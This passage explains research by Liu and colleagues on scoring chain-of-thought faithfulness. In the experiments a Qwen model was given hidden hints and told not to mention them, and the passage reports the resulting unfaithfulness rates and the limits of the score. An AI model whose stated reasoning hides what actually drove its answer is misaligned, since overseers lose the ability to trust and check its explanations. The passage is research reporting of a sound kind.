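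To test the score, Liu and colleagues told a Qwen model that an expert agreed with its original answer and instructed it not to mention this. Unfaithfulness at the answer step rose from 3.1% to 5.0% on MATH and from 2.9% to 6.2% on a harder set of maths problems. When they secretly gave the model an outline of the solution instead, unfaithfulness over the whole chain rose from 17.6% to 18.9% on MATH and from 26.0% to 32.8% on questions that require combining facts.

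These changes are in the expected direction, but most are small. The score also detects hints only indirectly, because it measures dependence on earlier steps, while a hint is part of the prompt. If a model copied its answer from a hint, the written steps might hardly affect the answer. D₁ and D₂ would then both be close to zero, and their ratio would mean little.

Liu's team found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers. On both sets of maths problems, the Qwen model was slightly less unfaithful at the answer step when its answer was wrong than when it was right, but on the questions that combine facts it was more unfaithful when wrong. The strong link in FaithCoT-Bench may therefore reflect how people recognise unfaithful chains as much as how models produce them.
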